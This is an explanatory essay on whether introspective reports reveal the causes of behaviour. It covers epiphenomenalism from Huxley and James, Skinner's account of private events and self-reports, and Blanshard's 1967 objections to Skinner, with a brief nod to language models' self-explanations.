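# Do introspective reports reveal the causes of behaviour? Epiphenomenalism, Skinner and the evidence

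## What would it mean for an introspective report to reveal a cause?

An introspective report is a person's statement about her own inner states or about why she acted, such as "my tooth hurts" or "I left because I was angry". People explain much of what they do in this way, and they usually believe each other. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether they should. Some have held that the images, feelings and intentions people cite do not cause behaviour. Others accept that inner states cause behaviour but doubt that people can tell which state caused which action. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same questions about language models, AI systems that can also produce explanations of their own behaviour when asked.

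The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way for a person, and nobody else, to learn about that person's current or very recent mental states. A man who discovers from his face in the mirror that he is angry has not introspected. He also cannot know by introspection alone that he was thinking about Montaigne yesterday; at most he can introspect a present memory of doing so.

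Now take a woman who picks up an umbrella on her way out. A neighbour asks why, and she says she took it because she pictured rain. Her answer raises three questions:

- Did the image affect the action? An inner state has *causal efficacy* if changing it, with the other causes held fixed, would change the behaviour.
- Does the report depend on the image? A report is *grounded* if it causally depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
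- Does the report correctly describe what produced the action? If so, it is *faithful*.

These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all of them is yes in the case that comes to mind first. But suppose she has taken the umbrella every weekday since October and would have taken it whatever she was thinking. She did picture rain, and if she had pictured snow, she would have said snow. Her report is therefore grounded in an image that played no part in her taking the umbrella. It is also unfaithful, but only because the word "because" wrongly implies that the image led her to take it.

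In another case, the image does send her back for the umbrella, but the neighbour asks a month later, when she has forgotten the morning entirely. She reasons that people who carry umbrellas have generally thought of rain, and says she must have pictured some. She is right, but the neighbour could have made the same guess, and she would have said the same thing just as readily if there had been no image. Her report is therefore faithful without being grounded.

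A report can also be based on a state that did affect the action and still be wrong about how it did so. Perhaps the image of rain reminded her that her sister wanted to borrow the umbrella, and she took the umbrella for her sister's sake. If she says "I pictured rain and didn't want to get wet", her report depends on the image, and the image did help cause her action, but through the reminder about her sister rather than a wish to stay dry.

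A report that names the image as a cause can be faithful only if the image had some efficacy. Apart from that, the answers can vary independently, and they call for different evidence. An experimenter has to alter the image and see whether the action changes to test efficacy, and whether the report changes to test if it is grounded. Neither experiment is enough to establish faithfulness, which also requires independent knowledge of how the action came about, to compare with what she said.

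(Many philosophers build something like grounding into introspection itself, by requiring that an introspective judgment depend on a state that was already there. Not every true self-description passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of someone who silently tells herself that she is now saying a certain phrase in her head, and who makes up the phrase, "haecceities of applesauce", only when she gets to it. What she tells herself is true, and she knows it, but she has not detected anything.)

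### Chains and common causes

A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm and does not cause it. A drop in air pressure causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this kind of case into a general principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out. Write B for the fall of the barometer, S for the storm and A for the drop in pressure. B and S occur together more often than chance would have it:

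p(B and S) > p(B) × p(S)

Yet once A is given, the surplus disappears:

p(B and S, given A) = p(B, given A) × p(S, given A)

A forecaster who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

Reichenbach's own example shows how large the surplus can be. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on one night in ten. Each of them falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3%, although neither ever infects the other.

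For the woman at the door there are two candidate arrangements:

Chain: brain event → image → action

Common cause: image ← brain event → action

In the chain, the image is one of the causes of her reaching for the umbrella. In the common cause, the same brain event produces the image and, separately, the reaching. Under either arrangement, she would repeatedly observe the image followed by the action. Adding that she would have left the umbrella behind if she had not pictured rain does not help her tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that this may be true under either arrangement, just as it may be true that there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen.

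Statistics could in principle distinguish the chain from the common cause. Among mornings with the same brain event, the image and the action would still be correlated if the image led to the action, but not if the brain event caused each separately. However, this test requires a record of the brain event, which she does not have. It also requires some mornings when the brain event occurred without the image, so that they can be compared with mornings when the image followed.

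The better method is to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the change must not depend on other causes of the outcome. If an experimenter sets the needle according to the air pressure, its position will still correlate with storms, so she should let a randomising device decide. The change must also affect the outcome only through the thing being tested. If patients recover because someone gave them a pill, and not because of what was in it, their recovery does not show that the drug works. Philosophers call a change that meets these conditions "surgical".

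It is hard to change one mental state without changing anything else. If an experimenter asks the woman to picture rain, she also hears the word "rain", and the word alone might lead her to the umbrella. This is the pill problem again, and it could undermine any experiment that changes what people imagine by telling them what to imagine.

### Huxley's whistle and James's shadow

Some philosophers think the common-cause arrangement holds in every case. *Epiphenomenalism* is the view that physical events in the brain cause mental events, and that mental events have no physical effects. On this view, a state of the nervous system produces both fear and a racing heart, and the fear does not make the heart race.

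The biologist T. H. Huxley gave the view its best-known statement in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He called the consciousness of animals a "collateral product" of the body's working, with no more power over it than a steam whistle has over a locomotive's machinery. He started with the example of a frog that has lost the front part of its brain, and with it (he supposed) all consciousness, but still swims and hops as well as before. He also described a French ex-sergeant with a brain injury who sometimes entered a state in which he showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks. In that state the man wrote a letter to his general while his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet. When he finished, he went back over the blank page in front of him and put in corrections where the words would have been. Huxley thought that what held for animals held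 for people too, so that the feeling of willing something is only a "symbol" in consciousness of the brain state that produces the act.

This is rather thin evidence, as Huxley partly admitted when he granted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Even if he was, the case would show only that elaborate behaviour can occur without consciousness, leaving open what consciousness does when it is present. In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the psychologist William James objected that the reasoning could also run the other way. Huxley had argued from the unconscious frog up to the human brain, but others had argued from the conscious brain down to the frog's spinal cord and concluded that the cord must have some feeling too. James wrote that such arguments could be used against each other forever.

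James stated the theory in order to reject it, but his images for it have lasted as long as Huxley's. He wrote that, under the theory, feeling affects the nervous processes behind it no more than a shadow affects the steps of the traveller it accompanies. He also compared feeling to a passenger who may stay on board but may not touch the helm. Doctors used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it, and James later applied the word to consciousness in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

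People accept such a view mostly because of an argument about physical causes, and hardly because of the frogs. Muscles contract when nerve impulses reach them, and the impulses come from other neurons or from the sense organs. However far back one follows the sequence, earlier physical events seem to be enough to cause each later one. *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach* (Baltimore, 2010) gives the principle as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim uses it: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.

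Suppose that a pain is something over and above the brain event that goes with it. If the pain made even one neuron behave differently from how physical forces alone would make it behave, the physical account of motion would be false. If it caused only what the neurons were causing anyway, the hand would have moved without it, and nobody could ever have grounds for mentioning it. So the pain does nothing. James illustrated the point with the manuscript of *Hamlet*. Someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings completely could explain every mark and erasure in it without once admitting that Shakespeare had thoughts.

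Anyone who holds that a pain *is* a brain event can reject the argument's supposition and say that the pain has all the effects the brain event has. Many philosophers now hold this view or something close to it, but they still face the worry that mental events might move the body only through their physical properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* illustrates this with a soprano who sings the word "freedom" on a high C and shatters a window. The pitch and loudness of her singing broke the glass, and the meaning of the word made no difference. Perhaps being a pain matters just as little to the movement of an arm. The same encyclopedia calls epiphenomenalism a theory of last resort, which seems fair, since its defenders mostly accept it because the alternatives look worse to them. It also has an awkward consequence for reports. Speech is a physical event, so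 on this theory no report of a pain could be an effect of the pain, and critics object that nobody could then know about her own pains at all.

### A weaker claim

Huxley's whistle is a slightly poor comparison, because the whistle does have effects. It doesn't help turn the wheels, but people on the platform hear it and step back. It better illustrates the more modest idea of a *byproduct*, which has the same cause as some behaviour but does not contribute to that behaviour. A state can be a byproduct with respect to one piece of behaviour and a cause of another. For example, someone who touches a hot stove may pull her hand away before she feels any pain. The pain did not cause that movement, but it may still make her swear, and it may be what she is talking about when she says that it hurts.

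The claim that the woman's image of rain is a byproduct is of this modest kind. It is a psychological claim about one image and one action, and it could be true even if her report depended completely on the image. Epiphenomenalism implies that every experience is a byproduct of whatever produces the behaviour it accompanies, but finding such byproducts, however many, would not establish epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism notes that the experiments cited in support of the view do not aim to show that conscious episodes play no part in producing reports of them. They cast doubt on whether those episodes affect other behaviour.

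Experiments can settle claims about byproducts, but not epiphenomenalism. The entry uses an example from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. An experimenter can show that the length of a mouse's tail does not cause the length of its offspring's tails by cutting the parents' tails and leaving their genes alone. But nobody can remove an experience while leaving the brain state that underlies it exactly as it was. An experimenter who changes a mental image also changes the brain. If behaviour then changes, the psychologist may conclude that imagery matters, but the epiphenomenalist will say that the neurons caused the change. If behaviour stays the same, the image did not affect it on that occasion, and little follows about experience in general.

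### From trained introspection to conditioning

Introspection was central to early laboratory psychology. From the middle of the nineteenth century, researchers such as Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt asked people how far two stimuli must differ before the difference becomes noticeable, or how faint a stimulus can be before it vanishes. Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and the American psychologist Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection, researchers still never reached agreement on many questions outside the measurement of the senses. The most famous dispute was over whether people can think without images, and when trained observers disagreed about that, researchers had no outside measurement to settle it.

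Behaviourism was a reaction against introspective psychology. In his 1913 manifesto, John B. Watson told psychologists to stop trying to make consciousness an object of experiment and to study outward behaviour instead. Behaviourism dominated psychology until the 1960s, when what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* calls the "cognitive revolution" brought back the study of inner processes, though it did little to restore introspection's standing.

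Behaviourists needed another explanation of behaviour. For B. F. Skinner, the most influential later behaviourist, a large part of it was *operant conditioning*, in which the past consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses the lever more. A woman who has stayed dry on grey mornings when she carried an umbrella, and got soaked when she didn't, comes to carry one when the sky is grey. This history might explain why she takes the umbrella without any reference to the rain she pictured. Skinner did not deny that people have such images, but he held that the image was another product of the same history and no part of the reason she took the umbrella.

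## What did Skinner say about images, feelings and self-reports?

Watson denied that mental images exist. Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, which reprints his 1963 essay "Behaviorism at Fifty", treated this denial as a blunder. He had heard that Watson had no visual imagery, so Watson may have been sincere. But Skinner thought the dispute over images distracted from the real argument, that behaviour which seems to be the product of mental activity may have another explanation. Accepting that argument does not require denying that people have mental images.

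Other behaviourists, more cautious than Watson, accepted that people have sensations and thoughts but kept them out of science because no second observer can check them. Skinner called this *methodological behaviourism* and his own position *radical behaviourism*. He explained the difference in *The operational analysis of psychological terms* (Skinner, 1945), a paper on how people learn words for inner states. Methodological behaviourists divide the world into public and private and study the public part. Skinner kept that distinction but dropped the one between physical and mental. His toothache, he wrote, was "just as physical as my typewriter", though nobody else could feel it. He also didn't think that science must leave out whatever it cannot measure. Physicists accept that someone who tosses a penny into the air also pushes the earth down a little, although nobody could detect the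 movement.

Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) includes the part of the universe inside a person's skin in the environment that acts on that person. He called a stimulus or response there a *private event* if only that person can observe it. An aching tooth produces a private stimulus, and silently rehearsing a telephone number is a private response, which Skinner also called covert behaviour.

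### Teaching a child to say "toothache"

Skinner asked how anyone can teach the word "toothache" without contact with the tooth. Teaching "red" is easier. A parent who can see the tomato approves when the child calls it red and doesn't approve when the child calls a lettuce red. This approval is *reinforcement*, a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, and after enough of it the colour comes to control the child's use of the word. The parent belongs to what Skinner called the *verbal community*, the speakers who teach a person to talk by rewarding some utterances and not others. But the method works only if the parent knows when the thing being named is present. Skinner described four ways around this difficulty.

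One way to teach someone to report pain is to go by something public that usually accompanies it. A boy falls and grazes his knee, and his mother sees the graze and teaches him to say "that hurts". He sees the graze too, but he also feels the pain, and that feeling may come to control the words, so that he later says "that hurts" about a pain that leaves no mark. Skinner pointed out that the graze and the pain need not always go together for this to work. The boy will still learn if his mother rewards him only now and then, and even if she sometimes gets it wrong.

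A toothache seldom shows on the outside, although a dentist may find a cavity. Parents more often infer the pain from the child's untaught reactions to it, such as holding his jaw, groaning or pulling a face. Skinner thought that most teaching about private stimuli relies on such reactions, and he admitted that the parents' inference is not always correct.

Children also learn to describe their own behaviour. A girl reads aloud, and her father tells her that she is reading. He relies on the sound, but she also feels her lips and tongue moving. When she later reads silently, enough of these sensations may remain for her to say correctly that she is reading. Moore (2001), in *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental*, a defence of Skinner's approach, gives several reasons why behaviour becomes covert, including that reading aloud annoys other people and reading silently is quicker.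 Moore also repeats Skinner's example of a passenger in the back seat who notices himself pressing his feet to the floor in an emergency and so discovers that he has been covertly driving the car.

Finally, a word may carry over from a public thing to a private one that resembles it. A child learns "sharp" from needles and knives and then applies it to a pain. Many words for pain began this way. "Excruciating" comes from crucifixion.

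All these methods depend on something public, which may not match the private event. Parents may teach two children to say "embarrassed" when they blush, though the children feel different things. Skinner presented his list as exhaustive and thought it explained why people had never developed a stable vocabulary for private events. A community can't teach the difference between diffidence and embarrassment as well as the difference between red and orange.

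### A social product

Skinner concluded that people know the objects around them better than they know their own minds, though they tend to assume the reverse. The verbal community has trouble teaching words for private events, so a person who learns from it can describe herself only imprecisely. A toothache she can't escape may be very familiar to her, but that doesn't give her precise words for it. He even thought that Descartes could not have started from "I think, therefore I am", because he had to start as a baby and be taught by other people to say such things.

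Skinner called awareness a social product. In his example, a gymnast turning a handspring responds very accurately to stimuli from her muscles and joints but may be unable to describe any of them. Describing them is a separate skill, which she learns only because other people ask her what she is doing, why, and how she knows.

However, a gymnast doing a handspring responds to very fine differences between inner stimuli without help from any verbal community. The community's handicap therefore explains why people *describe* their inner states crudely, but it does not establish how sensitive they are to those states. Skinner did not always separate description from sensitivity. He suggested that a child will not see two colours as different until someone has rewarded the child for distinguishing them, and that the same is probably true of events inside the skin. The argument about toothache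 does not support this much stronger claim, because a child with a single word for every pain may still limp with one and curl up with another.

Skinner also had an anatomical reason to doubt inner observation. Moore reports that Skinner suspected people may not have nerves going to the right places. If he was right, people cannot observe most of what happens in their nervous systems, however carefully they try. Early introspective psychologists, by contrast, had claimed that a trained observer could find as many as 42,415 different sensations.

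Questions about *why* someone acted are harder still. On Skinner's account, answering one correctly means identifying the circumstances and past consequences that produced the behaviour, and these may lie years back. In one procedure he described, people repeated what they thought they heard on a phonograph record. The record contained no speech like the phrases they produced. The phrases came from their own histories and surroundings, but they believed they were repeating the record. Sometimes people also have a motive for getting the cause wrong. A parent who hits a child out of revenge can expect more blame than one who does it for the child's own good, so parents usually give the second explanation. Skinner thought they could hide the real cause from themselves as well as from others.

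Even without such a motive, people can easily mistake a feeling for a cause. Skinner (1974), in *About Behaviorism*, gave the example of someone who speaks sharply to a friend and explains that he felt angry. He did feel angry, either just before he spoke or while he was speaking. That timing makes the feeling look like a cause, just as a barometer that falls before a storm could look like the storm's cause. People have cited feelings as causes for centuries.

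Skinner also had some evidence from a classroom, where he trained a hungry pigeon to turn clockwise by giving it food for movements closer and closer to a full turn. He then asked the students who had watched to write down what they had seen. They wrote that the pigeon expected food for the right behaviour, hoped that something would bring the food back, or felt that its action would produce food. They had seen only that food followed certain movements and that the pigeon then turned more often and more skilfully. Skinner thought the students were describing what they would have felt in the pigeon's place, using words they had learned from people who could not see the students' feelings either. He took the ease with which they wrote as "a sort of proof" that people rely heavily on public information even when they describe their own inner states.

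The demonstration shows only that people will attribute expectations to an animal on outward evidence alone. They may explain their own actions in the same way, in which case their explanations would not be based on any inner state. But someone lying still in bed can report a headache that no bystander would have guessed, which is hard to explain if she relies only on what a bystander could see. Skinner accepted that private stimuli probably play some part in such reports.

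### Seeing without anything seen

The woman who pictured rain before taking her umbrella seems to have been looking at something, and since there was no rain in the hall, it is natural to suppose that it was a picture in her mind. Skinner traced this idea to the Greeks, who could not understand how a person can know about an object across the room without touching it. One solution was that people know a copy of the object, an idea he found in Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A copy could also be there when the object is not, as in memories and hallucinations.

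Skinner replied with a thought experiment. Suppose someone coats the occipital lobes, the visual area at the back of the brain, with a photographic emulsion that, once developed, shows a reasonable picture of whatever the person was looking at. Skinner thought this would be a disaster for the science of vision, though many people would call it a triumph. Scientists would have to start again and explain how the person sees the picture in her occipital lobes, with less of the brain left to explain it with. A second copy further in would only raise the same question. Because the person has to see at some point, Skinner thought that she might as well see the world rather than a copy of it.

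Skinner therefore treated seeing as something people do. They learn to do it in front of actual objects but can also do it when the objects are absent, so "seeing does not imply something seen". A woman who recalls a friend's face is repeating some of what she did when the friend was in front of her, not looking at a stored picture. People can also see one thing as another. A hunter who badly wants a deer may see a distant companion as a deer, and shoot. Skinner remarked that people took a long time to understand that no wolf is present when they dream of one, and were taking much longer to accept that no representation of a wolf is present either.

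To report an image, people must also notice that they are seeing. They learn to do this because others ask them "Do you see that?" while the thing is in view. Later they can answer "Can you see it in your imagination?" in the same way. When the woman says she pictured rain, she is describing her own act of seeing, and on this theory she may well be right.

The emulsion argument works well against a picture that is useful only when somebody looks at it, but it is weaker against a record that the rest of the system can use without looking. The punched roll in a player piano, for example, determines which notes sound, though nothing inside the piano reads it as a person reads a score. Skinner agreed that past events change a person physically, sometimes for many years, so someone who can recall a face must differ inside from someone who never saw it. Whether that difference amounts to a stored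 representation depends on how it is organised and what the brain does with it, and settling that takes experiments on imagery and memory rather than a regress argument.

It is also unclear what seeing in the absence of the object consists of. Watson had identified thinking with silent speech, which at least involves muscles that someone could measure, but picturing a face has no obvious equivalent. In 1969 Skinner supposed that covert responses use the same organs as visible ones, on a smaller scale. Later, in remarks that Moore quotes, he accepted that some thinking may involve no muscles and left the problem to physiologists. By then "the behaviour of seeing" had come close to meaning "whatever the brain does when someone has an image". Skinner had given up the idea of an inner picture, but he had not shown that this activity makes no difference to what the person does next.

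### Mental way stations

Skinner used the phrase *mental way station* for an inner state that psychologists place between an event and a person's later behaviour. For example, they may explain an adult's troubled behaviour by supposing that childhood punishment produced anxiety, which then produced the behaviour. This explanation is attractive because the anxiety seems to fill the gap of many years between the punishment and the behaviour. Skinner wanted to study directly how the punishment affected the behaviour.

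He complained that explanations tend to stop at the way station. A psychologist who traces behaviour to anxiety still has to explain the anxiety. He noted that psychoanalysts had written thousands of times that a patient repressed a memory because it was intolerable, but had hardly ever suggested why it was intolerable. Evidence about way stations also comes largely from self-description, with all its faults. People may get the order of events wrong. Someone who says "I was hungrier than I thought" is probably judging from how she ate. A patient who remembers a repressed wish and gets better may have remembered it because therapy had already changed her behaviour.

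These complaints about unfinished explanations are reasonable, but the way station could still be a cause of behaviour. A domino in the middle of a row doesn't explain why the row began to fall, but the last domino wouldn't fall without it.

In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner wrote that introspection reveals "collateral products" of a person's genetic and environmental history. Huxley had used the same words for the consciousness of animals. *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* (Moore, 2013) quotes a 1987 passage in which Skinner was still accusing cognitive scientists of mistaking feelings for causes when they were collateral effects of the causes. On this view, a person's history produces the feeling and, separately, the behaviour, so the feeling does not cause the behaviour.

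Skinner's objections to way stations apply when a feeling is a real but unexplained link in a causal chain. When he calls feelings collateral products, he is describing a common cause that produces both the feeling and the behaviour. He did not think either arrangement always holds. In *Science and Human Behavior* he wrote that a private event is at best a link in a causal chain and usually not even that. He held that when people think before they act, the thought and the action usually come from the same variables.

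Skinner's "usually" reflects a limit of his experiments. He had excellent evidence that consequences shape behaviour, since he could make a pigeon turn in circles. But the pigeon would turn in circles whether or not a feeling linked its history to its behaviour. To show that a feeling is not a link, an experimenter would have to change the feeling while holding the history fixed, and the training of pigeons includes no such test. Skinner instead predicted that physiology would show that what people notice by introspection is a small and relatively unimportant part of what goes on inside them, and not the part that connects their history with their behaviour. That might be true, but experiments on reinforcement alone could not establish it.

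### Was Skinner an epiphenomenalist?

The philosopher Richard Creel read Skinner as an epiphenomenalist, and titled his 1980 paper on Skinner's account of private events *Radical Epiphenomenalism*. His reading is understandable, since Skinner even used Huxley's vocabulary.

Skinner, though, used the word to challenge other behaviourists. In *About Behaviorism* he said that methodological behaviourists accepted the existence of mental events and then ignored them, and he asked whether they really meant that feelings were "merely epiphenomena". He held that introspection reveals only the observer's body. If a toothache is itself a physical state, it can have physical effects, so his collateral products are better understood as byproducts in the modest sense than as epiphenomena. In 1967 he and the philosopher Brand Blanshard debated the further question of whether a description of the body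 leaves out the experience itself.

Skinner's theory of language requires private events to have effects. A child learns to say "my tooth hurts" when a private stimulus comes to control the words. Saying them is behaviour, so at least one inner event helps to cause behaviour. If Skinner also held that inner events never cause behaviour, he contradicted himself.

Skinner avoided epiphenomenalism when he was being careful. Overskeid (2018), in *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?*, quotes a 1984 remark in which Skinner allowed that private events "may be called causes, but not initiating causes". A toothache helps to produce a child's complaint, but decay produced the ache, and other people taught the child which words to use. Moore describes the ache's role as *discriminative control*, the way a green light affects what a driver does because of her past experience at traffic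 lights. According to Moore (1984), in *On privacy, causes, and contingencies*, a private event can serve as such a signal, as a response or as a reinforcer, but its influence must trace back at some point to a public event.

Others in Skinner's tradition agree that private events are physical and can help control behaviour. Sam Leigland has defended this position, and Henry Schlinger wrote in 2009 that behaviour analysts, as Skinner's successors call themselves, recognise private events and their role in behaviour. *Response*, a reply to one of Schlinger's later commentaries, quotes that statement back to him.

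A private event can be a cause of behaviour even if it is not an initiating cause. Behaviourists count a traffic light and a pigeon's food deprivation as causes, although these have causes of their own, since somebody wired the light and somebody withheld the food. Overskeid notes that nobody has fully explained how an ordinary cause differs from an initiating one, and he uses one of Skinner's own examples to argue that interpretations can be causes. A man sees a faint haze at the edge of a forest. If he takes it for fog, he walks on, but if he takes it for smoke, he runs to raise the alarm. The haze is the same in both cases, so his interpretation helps cause what he does. Skinner also wrote that an intention, even one formed silently, can be a "true precursor" of later behaviour.

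What remains is mostly a point about method. Skinner wanted to predict and control behaviour, and an experimenter can withhold food but can't directly change someone's hunger. That is a good reason to study the environment, but it doesn't show whether anger helped cause the man to snap at his friend. If an ache can control the words "my tooth hurts", Skinner's general theory also allows the bodily state of anger to contribute to a sharp remark. He could reply that feeling angry partly consists of noticing that one has already begun to lash out, as feeling hungry may partly consist of noticing that one is eating. That may sometimes be true, but he would have to show it for each feeling and each action, and could not infer it from the fact that both have a history.

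### Behaviourists who would do without private events

Skinner made little use of private events in practice. He told readers of *Science and Human Behavior* that the issue was seldom crucial for controlling behaviour, and that those with practical interests could skip the chapter. Some later behaviourists wanted to go further and drop private events from the science. Catania (2011), in *On Baum's Public Claim That He Has No Significant Private Events*, a hostile reply to the behaviour analyst William Baum, summarises Baum as holding that the details of how people come to talk about private events stop mattering on a *molar* scale, meaning when behaviour is viewed over long periods. Baum (2026), in *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, still describes all behaviour as extended activities controlled by extended relations with the environment. Howard Rachlin,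 who taught in the same tradition, held that a mental term stands for a pattern of overt behaviour. In his view, saying that a man is in pain describes how he acts over time, such as chewing mostly on one side, avoiding cold drinks and ringing the dentist.

Moore objects that Rachlin confuses how people learn a word with what makes them say it now. A teacher needs public evidence of a toothache to teach a child the word "toothache", but once the child knows the word, the tooth alone may prompt him to say it. This seems right for pains, since it is hard to see how a pattern of behaviour spread over several weeks could make someone say "ow" at a particular moment.

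But Moore's side has a problem with evidence, which Skinner himself pointed out in 1945. A scientist is supposed to know the stimulus independently and predict the response from it, but with private events the scientist usually hears the response and infers the stimulus. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* (2020) warns that such explanations become circular if the cause is unobservable by definition. Better instruments may not solve this problem. The paper discusses Baum's case of a machine that prints out a person's thoughts from measurements of her body, and she denies having had them. It is unclear how anyone could decide whether she or the machine was right.

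When someone complains of a toothache, a dentist can identify the private stimulus without relying on the complaint by finding the cavity, and can test its effect by numbing the nerve and seeing whether the complaints stop. Depression is a harder case. Skinner hoped to find the events inside a person that control the words "I am depressed". *A Non-mediational Approach to Emotions and Feelings* (2019) objects that he was treating the statement as if it were like "I have a stone in my shoe". The word "depressed" may describe how someone has been sleeping, working and talking for months, rather than any single event inside or outside the person. Baum and Rachlin have a much stronger case here than they do with toothache.

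## Did Blanshard's objections defeat Skinner's view?

In March 1967 the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* printed a debate between Skinner and the philosopher Blanshard, who found Skinner's view of feelings incredible. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Blanshard (1967) argued that consciousness exists and differs from any change in the body, that behaviourists who deny this come into conflict with the science they admire, and that practical life makes no sense if conscious motives have no effect on action. Skinner defended his view in a reply, and Blanshard then gave the final response.

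Skinner began by conceding more than he needed to when he said that Blanshard had correctly stated the behaviourist principle that ideas, motives and feelings play no part in determining conduct. His more careful remarks elsewhere allow that a private event can be a cause, though not an initiating one. Here he objected only to the reason Blanshard had given for the principle, that nobody else can observe a feeling. Skinner answered that a science of behaviour may not overlook anything that determines conduct, however hard it is to get at.

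Blanshard and Skinner disagreed about whether feelings are physical and about whether they affect behaviour. Blanshard held that feelings are not physical but do affect behaviour, while Skinner, in this debate at least, held that they are physical but do not affect it. The questions are independent, since epiphenomenalists answer no to both and many materialists answer yes to both. Blanshard often conflated the two questions, but his case that feelings affect behaviour is much better than his case that they are not physical.

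### The toothache that has no velocity

Blanshard argued that a toothache and a motion of particles are different things because they have different properties. A motion has a speed and a direction, which nobody can sensibly ask about in the case of a toothache. People also call toothaches dull or excruciating, words that make no sense when applied to a motion.

Skinner replied that physical objects can be dull or sharp even if motions can't, and that a sharp pain is the kind of pain a sharp object causes. Blanshard answered this easily. Dull headaches don't usually come from dull objects, and an effect need not resemble its cause anyway. A knife is also sharp because of its shape, and a pain has no shape. Skinner's explanation of where the words came from does not show that the pain is physical.

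Skinner had a better answer, which he only touched on when he remarked that the phrase "physical movement" made Blanshard's case look stronger than it was. Many physical events are not movements in a particular direction. A power cut has no velocity, and neither does the cooling of a cup of tea, although the cooling consists entirely of what particles are doing. A toothache could likewise be a complicated condition of the nervous system that has no velocity. Blanshard could still ask why such a condition should hurt, and Skinner had no answer to that, but the argument from velocity rules out only a crude version of Skinner's view.

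Blanshard next imagined a behaviourist, Mr B., at the dentist. The dentist warns him that the treatment may be painful and offers cocaine, and he accepts. Blanshard thought Mr B. wants to avoid the pain and not the physical event that comes with it, since physically that event is no more objectionable than a million others. But if the pain is the physical event, Mr B. avoids both by avoiding either, so the argument will persuade only those who already think the two are different.

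The visit to the dentist is more convincing evidence that pain matters to behaviour. Mr B. says yes to the cocaine, and he would presumably say no if he expected to feel nothing. That suggests that pain, or at least the expectation of it, affects what he says, whether or not pain is physical. Blanshard's dualism makes this effect harder to understand, because he then has to explain how something non-physical makes Mr B. open his mouth and say yes.

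Blanshard also asked why a child who has tasted sugar and quinine takes the sugar again and avoids the quinine. Skinner would answer that sugar reinforces the behaviour. But "reinforces" only means that the behaviour becomes more frequent, and Blanshard wanted to know why it does. He thought the obvious answer was that sugar is pleasant. Skinner did not address this in his reply. Pleasure would explain just as little if the only sign of it were that the child took the sugar again. Blanshard would have needed some separate sign, such as the child's face at the first taste.

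### Where is Einstein?

Blanshard asked where the image is when someone pictures Einstein's face. It is not in the room, and no surgeon would find it in the skull. Skinner could not place it in consciousness, because he recognised no such place. That seemed to leave the image somewhere out in nature, an idea Blanshard expected a physicist to scorn. He made the same point about the bats' heads that a drunk man sees coming out of the wallpaper, and about the colours of a rainbow, which he thought physicists had long ago located in the mind rather than the sky.

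Skinner replied with his theory that seeing is something people do, and can do even when there is nothing to see. To support it, he imagined someone showing you a photograph of a group of scientists and asking "Is Einstein there?" You say yes. He then asks "Do you see Einstein?" and you say yes again. If the second answer only repeated the first, there would be no difference between seeing Einstein and seeing that you see him. Skinner suggested that the second answer reports your own response rather than the man in the photograph, and you can give the same report when there is no photograph.

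Blanshard found this incredible. In his own experience, seeing always meant seeing something, and picturing a face was about as different from making a bodily adjustment as anything could be. He complained that Skinner had reduced the object to the act of responding to it because, as a materialist, he had no other way to account for it.

Skinner seems to be right about location. A woman can hunt for a ring that a jeweller melted down last year, so the ring need not be anywhere for her to hunt for it. If picturing Einstein is like hunting in this respect, there need be no object to locate. Blanshard's sense that there is one reflects how picturing feels, which Skinner could accept. But Blanshard was right that the theory leaves a lot out. It left the behaviour of seeing very obscure, and Skinner himself wrote of that behaviour "no matter how obscure its dimensions".

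Blanshard mentioned a case that is more damaging to Skinner's view, though neither man pressed it. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton had described a portrait painter whose imagery was so vivid that he could go on painting from it after the sitter had left. Suppose Skinner is right that the painter has no inner picture, only the activity of seeing his absent sitter. That activity still seems to guide the brush, since if he "sees" a longer nose, he will presumably paint one. Denying the inner picture therefore still leaves an inner cause, because by Skinner's own account a private response would be helping to produce a public one.

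### Hatred, ideas and jealousy

Finally, Blanshard argued that if conscious motives have no effects, conclusions follow that he expected readers to find absurd. Hitler's hatred of the Jews would have contributed nothing to his orders to exterminate them, Newton's ideas about gravitation would never have influenced a word he wrote, and Othello's jealousy would not have moved him to kill Desdemona. Nobody would ever have done anything because he thought it was his duty, and no gourmet would ever have chosen a dish because he wanted it.

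Skinner accepted the examples he discussed and asked why they were absurd. Other people infer Hitler's hatred from a long series of things he said and did. Hitler knew a little more, since he could notice small actions that nobody else saw and the reactions of his own nervous system. But Skinner held that no part of this pattern caused any other part, and that events in Hitler's past caused all of it. He said much the same about Newton, arguing that the ideas Newton did not quite express did not cause the ones he did express.

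Skinner compared Othello's jealousy to the pain Othello feels when he fatally stabs himself. The wound causes both the pain and the death, so the pain does not kill him. Skinner thought that jealousy likewise did not cause the murder, and that "a common cause was involved in each case". The common cause of the jealousy and the murder would be found in what Iago did to Othello.

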